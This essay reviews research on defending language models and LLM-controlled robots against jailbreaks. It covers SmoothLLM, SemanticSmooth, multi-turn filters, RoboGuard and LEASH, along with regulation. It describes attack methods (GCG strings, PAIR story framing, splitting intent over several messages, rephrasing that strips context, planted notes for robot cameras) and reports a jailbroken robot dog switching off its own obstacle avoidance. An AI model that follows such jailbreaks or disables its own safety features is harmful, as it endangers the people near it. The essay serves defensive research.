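In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, an organization wants to stop GCG-style attacks on Llama-2 at least 95% of the time and accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$. On the fitted curve, six changed characters are enough to meet that limit, so $k = 6$. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character string, changing 10% of the characters gives an $\alpha$ of at least about 0.93. They suggest ten copies, which is more than enough.

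The new certificate is more believable, but it depends on measurements of past attacks. The fitted values differ for every combination of model, attack and type of change, so an operator would have to measure them for each one. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only models with 7 billion parameters, and they assume the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense. An attacker who knew about SmoothLLM could search for strings that still work with typos in them, and the old measurements wouldn't apply to those.

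Another problem is that the definition concerns a single string, but the curve pools results from many. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every string works 5% of the time, and voting would then nearly eliminate the attacks. It could also mean that one string in twenty works every time. Voting does nothing against such a string, so the success rate would stay at 5% however many copies the operator used. The pooled curve would look the same in both cases, so it supports something closer to an estimate than a guarantee.

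Robey's claims became more cautious over time. In the 2023 abstract of *SmoothLLM*, the team claimed to reduce attack success rates on numerous popular models "to below one percentage point," to avoid "unnecessary conservatism" and to offer "provable guarantees on attack mitigation." In the journal version of *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2025) claim "improved robustness" against four named attacks and acknowledge a "small, though non-negligible trade-off" with ordinary performance. The abstract no longer mentions provable guarantees. The later wording fits the evidence much better, although "small" understates the trade-off, since the defense lowered Vicuna's score on exact instructions by more than half.

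### Rewriting the prompt instead of misspelling it

SemanticSmooth, the defense that Ji and colleagues propose, keeps the copies and the vote but replaces the typos with rewriting. A language model can rewrite the prompt in seven ways that are supposed to keep its meaning: correcting the spelling, changing the verb tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing and reformatting. Correcting the spelling removes much of a GCG string, while a summary can remove the fictional story that makes a PAIR prompt work. A small network learns which kinds of rewriting to use for each prompt, favoring summaries and reformatting for attacks and light edits for harmless requests.

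Ji and colleagues ran PAIR directly against the defended models, so that it could adjust its prompts to the defense. They did the same with AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks through many small variations. They also tested erase-and-check, a defense that looks for attacks by examining parts of the prompt separately. These are the results for Vicuna:

| Defense | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | Instructions followed |
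|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 90% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM, scattered replacements | 48% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 28% | 60% | 22.9% |
| SemanticSmooth, learned choice | 34% | 42% | 44.2% |

SemanticSmooth offers the best balance, and its result on AutoDAN is especially encouraging because the network wasn't trained on any AutoDAN prompts. It was trained on other prompts from PAIR and the instruction test, which may have helped it in those two columns. The tests covered only 50 harmful requests, and Llama-2's instruction score fell from 44.7% to 31.1%, a larger drop than Vicuna's. A third of PAIR's attacks on Vicuna still succeeded, which is far too many for a system that needs to be secure.

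When Vicuna paraphrased prompts containing GCG's gibberish, it often produced a readable request, such as one to give the answer as computer code or in a cheerful tone. People shown a model's answer and two such paraphrases picked the one that matched the answer 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GCG's strings may therefore work partly by conveying the same tricks that human jailbreakers use.

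### Safer training data and longer conversations

SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth both leave the model unchanged. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which Robey wrote with Pratyush Maini and others, changes the text a model first learns from. In one of its methods, a language model rewrites harmful text as a conversation between a parent and a middle-school child. The parent has to cover the original ideas while explaining why they are sensitive, and each sentence has to be safe even out of context. A model trained on these conversations would learn about a dangerous subject together with the reasons for caution. Someone who downloads the model also gets whatever it learned this way, but can leave out a wrapper like SmoothLLM.

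Attackers can also spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025; journal version February 2026) defends against this with control barrier functions, which Robey had earlier used to keep robots in safe states. It treats a conversation as a system whose state changes with each message. One small network keeps a running summary of the conversation, and another uses that summary and the user's next message to predict whether the answer would be harmful. If the predicted risk is too high, a filter blocks the message before it reaches the model.

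On GPT-4o, the filter reduced the success rate of one multi-turn attack, ActorAttack, from 60% to 3.5%. The rates for two other attacks fell by about half, to 26% and 32.5%. GPT-4o both labeled the training conversations and judged the tests, so the results could hide any mistakes it made in both. The same strict setting lowered Llama-3-8B's score on a general knowledge exam from 66% to 47% because the filter blocked harmless questions. Hu and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee. Like SmoothLLM's, it depends on assumptions about the attacker, in this case that the training attacks are the worst that could occur. It also requires the networks to model the conversation accurately.

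### Several defenses around one model

Robey doesn't expect any one of these methods to be enough. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), he commented on a filter that checks both the questions sent to Claude and its answers. The filter had reduced the success rate of 10,000 automatically written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while adding almost 25% to computing costs. Robey praised the scale of the testing, but when he tried the filter, it often refused basic questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an updated version increased refusals by only 0.38%.

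In the same article, Robey recommended surrounding a model with several systems whose protections differ but overlap. Layering helps much more when the defenses fail on different attacks. If two defenses each let through 20% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 4% get past both, but if the same attacks beat both, the figure is still 20%. Adding a perplexity filter to SmoothLLM would help little against GCG, for example, because both already stop it. Every layer can also refuse some harmless requests, and Robey called getting defenses right "always a balancing act." Evaluations from 2026 also suggest that published defenses reduce the success of adaptive attacks without reliably stopping them. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which proposes a rival method, found that earlier training-based defenses helped but fell short of newer ones. *One Turn Too Late* describes even well-guarded commercial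 models as vulnerable to attackers who spread their intent over several messages.

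## Why a robot is harder to protect than a chatbot

A person has to act on the text a jailbroken chatbot produces, but a robot controlled by a language model can act on the model's output directly. In *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*, Robey argues that this makes robots more important to test than chatbots, since most of what people extract from chatbots is already available through a web search.

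### The RoboPAIR experiments

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) attacked three systems in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*. Nvidia's Dolphins is an open model that plans a car's actions from short driving videos. The Clearpath Jackal is a wheeled robot, which the team ran with GPT-4o as its planner, the component that chooses the robot's actions. The Unitree Go2, a robot dog that sells for as little as $3,500, passes spoken commands to GPT-3.5.

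The team's attack, RoboPAIR, adapts PAIR to produce commands that a robot can execute. Each system faced seven harmful tasks, such as driving into pedestrians or blocking an emergency exit, with five trials per task. The team compared RoboPAIR with plain requests, with the original PAIR, with a fixed jailbreak template and with a simple rephrasing that asked for the same movements but left out details of the situation. These are the successes out of 35 trials:

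| System | Direct request | Simple rephrasing | Fixed template | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 5 | 35 | 33 | 9 | 35 |
| Jackal | 1 | 32 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Go2 | 3 | 34 | 31 | 17 | 35 |

A perfect score on 35 trials is compatible with a true success rate near 90%, because an attack that works 90% of the time would still succeed in all 35 about 2.5% of the time ($0.9^{35} \approx 0.025$). Five trials of the same task also tend to have similar results, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 35 independent trials would provide. The definition of success also varied by system. The Go2 had to physically carry out the action, whereas Dolphins only wrote plans, without moving a car.

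RoboPAIR beat the simple rephrasing by at most three trials. Robey and his coauthors ask whether jailbreaking robots like these requires an automated attack, and they conclude that such robots are "fundamentally unaligned," even when nobody is trying hard to deceive them.

### Does chatbot alignment carry over?

Robey and colleagues argue more generally from these results that a model that refuses well as a chatbot can still be unsafe in control of a robot. Chatbots learn to refuse requests whose wording shows that they are harmful. But harm from a robot is context-dependent, meaning that it depends on the robot's surroundings. Walking forward, for example, is safe in an empty room and dangerous if someone is in the way.

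The first premise is true of many actions, but it doesn't separate robots from chatbots as sharply as Robey and his coauthors suggest. Ordering a robot to find a weapon and hurt someone is harmful in any setting. Chatbots also get requests whose harm depends on context, since a nurse and a poisoner might ask the same question about lethal doses. Barez (2026), one of Robey's later coauthors, overstates the contrast in *AI robots can go rogue* by calling chatbot safety "absolute." A chatbot usually can't check a user's intentions, but a robot's camera can often show the person standing in its path. In that respect a robot should be easier to protect, if its model uses what the camera shows.

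The simple rephrasing is good evidence for the second premise, at least for the models of 2024. Each system almost always complied with the rephrased request, even though it had just refused the full one. The full request was still part of the conversation, so the model had the information it needed to recognize why the movements were harmful.

Newer models do better. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboRisk, a benchmark in which language models control a robot arm. Some of its instructions sound harmless but would cause harm in the scene the camera shows. In one task, the user asks for an item to be put into a bowl of water, and the item is a phone. Without added safeguards, GPT-6 Astra avoided harm in 88.5% of runs on such tasks and Gemini 4 Argon in 97.7%, but GPT-6 Luna did so in only 17.2%. The best current models therefore judge the scene as well as the words. However,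 RoboRisk doesn't include users who disguise a harmful purpose, so it doesn't show whether these models would resist RoboPAIR.

The conclusion also needs qualification, because the three systems refused 96 of the 105 direct requests. Much of their alignment did carry over, but it failed when the wording changed slightly. In Communications of the ACM's *When Images Fool AI Models* (2025), Robey goes further and calls the downstream system "much more vulnerable than the standalone technology itself." That may well be true, but the RoboPAIR experiments didn't compare a robot with the same model answering the same requests as a chatbot. PAIR did no better against the two robots that used GPT models than it had against GPT chatbots, partly because it often produced commands that the robot couldn't execute.

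### How much danger, then and now

In 2024 the team conceded that these robots did not yet pose a truly catastrophic risk. None of the three had the situational awareness or reasoning ability to do harm without targeted prompting in a specific setting. Attacking the Jackal or the Go2 also required physical access to the robot.

The point about reasoning has quickly become dated. Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, can control robot arms without any training on them, although it is slow, expensive and poor at delicate work. In one of the tests they cite, it succeeded far more often than a specialized robot model but took about 285 times as long per decision. The robots themselves have also improved. In 2026, a humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, compared with more than two and a half hours the year before. Barez points out,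 however, that it followed a pre-mapped track with a support crew behind it. "Yet" still seems fair, but by a much smaller margin than in 2024.

Physical access may also become less of a barrier, because an attacker can leave written instructions where a robot's camera will see them. RoboRisk includes simple attacks like this, using paper notes, labels and a tablet screen. They worked in only one of 144 simulated runs without safeguards. That is reassuring, but nobody had refined the notes against the models as RoboPAIR refines its prompts.

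### How RoboGuard works

A guardrail is a check outside the model that blocks or changes unsafe outputs or actions. Guardrails designed for chatbots fit robots poorly, because a filter that reads only the prompt can't tell whether anyone is standing in the corridor. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, therefore built RoboGuard, which takes the robot's surroundings into account:

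1. Before the robot starts work, its operator writes general safety rules in ordinary language. The experiments used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas.
2. As the robot moves, its sensors build a world model, which is a map of the places it can reach and the objects it has found.
3. A second language model reads the rules and the map, reasons about each rule in turn, and writes formal constraints for this particular scene. It never sees the user's prompt, so the user has no direct way to jailbreak it.
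4. A program translates the main model's plan into the same formal language and checks it against the constraints. A plan that satisfies them goes ahead. If a plan breaks one, the program substitutes behavior that satisfies them all.

The formal language is linear temporal logic, which adds ideas about time to ordinary logic. The symbol $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point from now on." If there is a person in the hallway, the second model might write the first of these constraints, and for a doorway that the robot must not block, the second:

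$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{person}) \qquad\qquad \mathbf{G}\big(\text{goto}(\text{doorway}) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{doorway})\big)$$

The first prohibits the robot from ever going to the person. The second requires that if the robot goes to the doorway, it later goes somewhere else.

Ravichandran and colleagues point out that the final plan will satisfy the constraints whatever the user asks for. This guarantee is only as good as the constraints. The model's stated reason for the paper's doorway constraint is that the robot must leave immediately, but the formula only requires it to leave eventually, so a robot that stood in a fire exit for ten minutes before moving on would comply. They also describe the substitute plan as following the user's wishes as far as safety allows, but in their pseudocode the program throws out the whole unsafe plan and keeps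 only the constraints.

In simulation, RoboPAIR got an unprotected robot to carry out unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. The robot still completed all of its safe tasks. The team then let RoboPAIR adapt to RoboGuard. The attack succeeded 2.5% of the time when it had access only to RoboGuard's inputs and outputs, and 5.2% when it also had the map and the constraints. Much of the protection came from having the second model write out its reasoning. In one set of simulated environments, removing that step raised the attack's success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

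On a physical Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. As with RoboPAIR's own perfect score, 35 trials are too few to be conclusive, and zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%.

All of these attacks changed the prompt, and none interfered with the robot's sensors. In one test, the team told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard had nothing to forbid and let the robot explore. It blocked the plan once the robot had detected someone, but it would not have protected a person the sensors missed. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate, current map and that attackers can also deceive a robot's perception. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), a later paper that Robey co-wrote, a model that handles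 both images and text works out the rules from the robot's surroundings as it goes. The paper also analyzes how far the system's safety guarantees hold when perception is uncertain.

RoboGuard also needs a plan made of named steps, such as going to a place or inspecting an object. Vision-language-action models turn images and instructions directly into movements without producing such a plan, so they will need their own guardrails.

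### Rules, checks and training

In *Beyond alignment*, published in *Science Robotics* in April 2026, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues recommend three kinds of defense. GRASP Lab describes them as explicit rules in the model's standing instructions, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that helps a robot recognize when an action is unsafe. The last resembles safety pretraining for text models. Robey and his coauthors want all three because any single safeguard can fail.

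A position paper from the 2026 ICML conference, *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, puts much more weight on outside checks. It argues that safety trained into a model can't replace them, because training doesn't create a boundary that every command must cross before the robot moves. One of the RoboPAIR experiments supports this by showing that a safety feature offers little protection against jailbreaks if a jailbroken model can disable it. The team got the Go2 to switch off its own obstacle avoidance, after which it would walk into whatever was in front of it.

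Barez recommends safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as an emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. These would prevent many injuries. But the online essay *open questions in physical ai safety* distinguishes action safety, which means avoiding collisions and excessive force, from decision safety, which means choosing the right action for the situation. Existing methods handle action safety well, but decision safety is a new problem. For example, an emergency brake doesn't stop a robot from gently lowering a phone into water. To prevent that, a guardrail has to interpret the scene, which at present means using a second AI model. This makes the robot less dependent on one model, but the second model can also make mistakes.

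RoboRisk offers some evidence on how well rules and checks work together. Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH, a system that gives the planner 13 written safety rules and adds three checks based on them. A separate model reviews the task at the start, each proposed action, and risky moments such as opening the gripper or pouring. The table shows harm rates for four models in simulation. In "safer route" tasks, the robot must avoid a hazard, for instance by carrying a drink around a laptop instead of over it. In "sudden hazard" tasks, a hazard appears partway through, such as a hand reaching into the basket where the robot is about to put a knife.

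| Model | Safer route, no safeguards | Sudden hazard, no safeguards | All tasks, no safeguards | All tasks, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 2% | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 9% | 18% | 1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22% | 18% | 9% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 71% | 78% | 61% | 13% |

The benchmark counts near misses as harm, so carrying milk over a laptop counts even if nothing spills. The rates therefore overstate actual damage, but they show how rarely models take precautions nobody asked for.

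Explicit rules seem to have provided much of the protection. The first check stopped about half of the harmful tasks, and the two strongest GPT models, which had the same rules, refused the rest. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the rules and the checks separately, so exactly how much each contributed is unknown. Rules also work only if the model follows them. Gemini 4 Argon sometimes ignored them, and LEASH did not reduce that model's harm rate on sudden hazards.

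The checks also couldn't make up for a poor planner. On a physical arm, Grok 4.7 caused harm in 10 of 13 runs without LEASH and in 5 of 13 with it, partly because its movements were unstable. The position paper is right that a well-trained model isn't enough, but checks don't remove the need for one. This favors the layered approach in *Science Robotics*, although RoboRisk didn't test the third layer because nobody retrained a model. RoboRisk also doesn't show how well LEASH would withstand a jailbreak. Unlike RoboGuard's second model, LEASH's checks read the user's instructions, so a deceptive prompt might fool them as well as the planner.

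Caution can also make a robot less useful. On the physical arm, the four stronger models never managed to move a cleaver around a person's hand or pass someone a small knife safely, with or without LEASH. They often did nothing, and a robot that stops whenever people are nearby is safe but not much use in a kitchen or a hospital. On simulated tasks that require memory, GPT-6 Astra's rate of safe completion fell from 67% to 49% with LEASH.

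### Certification, liability and competition

In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) review rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and conclude that those for industrial robots and self-driving cars leave large gaps when applied to such robots. Cars mostly stay on roads, but a general-purpose robot might work in a home one day and a school the next. The researchers want governments to require safety tests and certification before a robot goes on public sale, with stricter standards for riskier uses. Lawmakers could also restrict each robot to the settings it is certified for.

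Testing a robot for safety is difficult because harm depends on context, and no test can include every room and every object. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in a thousand tries, a tester needs about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure, and the result applies only to conditions like those in the test. Perlo and colleagues accept that exhaustive testing won't work and that safety claims will have to be statistical. Restricting robots to certified settings is probably the most useful part of their proposal, because it narrows what a test has to cover.

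They also want robots to carry "black boxes" that record what happened before an accident. They call EU law contradictory on how long companies must keep this data, because one regulation requires a year and another at least six months. A company that keeps the data for a year complies with both, so the rules seem mismatched rather than contradictory.

Liability is a more serious problem. Many robot companies rent their language models from other firms. The RoboPAIR paper notes that these companies may be unable to retrain the models, and that the models' owners may have little reason to do it for them. If a robot injures someone, each company could blame the other. Perlo and colleagues point to the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes a designated company legally responsible while a car drives itself, and suggest similar roles for other robots. Injured people would then have someone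 to sue, and the designated company would have a reason to demand safer models from its supplier.

The paper also urges governments to prepare for job losses, concentrated wealth and emotional dependence on robots. These concerns are reasonable, but they are based on forecasts and other people's research, and Robey's experiments don't address them.

Perlo and colleagues warn that the money to be made from selling robots quickly could push companies away from safety. They are answering the objection that regulation may be unnecessary because safety could become a selling point, as privacy has for Apple. In Communications of the ACM, Robey calls for legislative pressure on both model providers and the companies that build on their models, to create "a race to the top for competing over safety standards" like the current race over capabilities.

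For that to work, buyers and regulators need a trustworthy way to compare products. Companies already compete on capability benchmarks, but Perlo and colleagues found few safety benchmarks for robots in 2025. RoboRisk helps fill the gap, but it has only 105 tasks, all of which Zhu and colleagues have published. A company could train its robots to pass those tasks without making them safer in other situations, so regulators would need to keep some of their tests secret.
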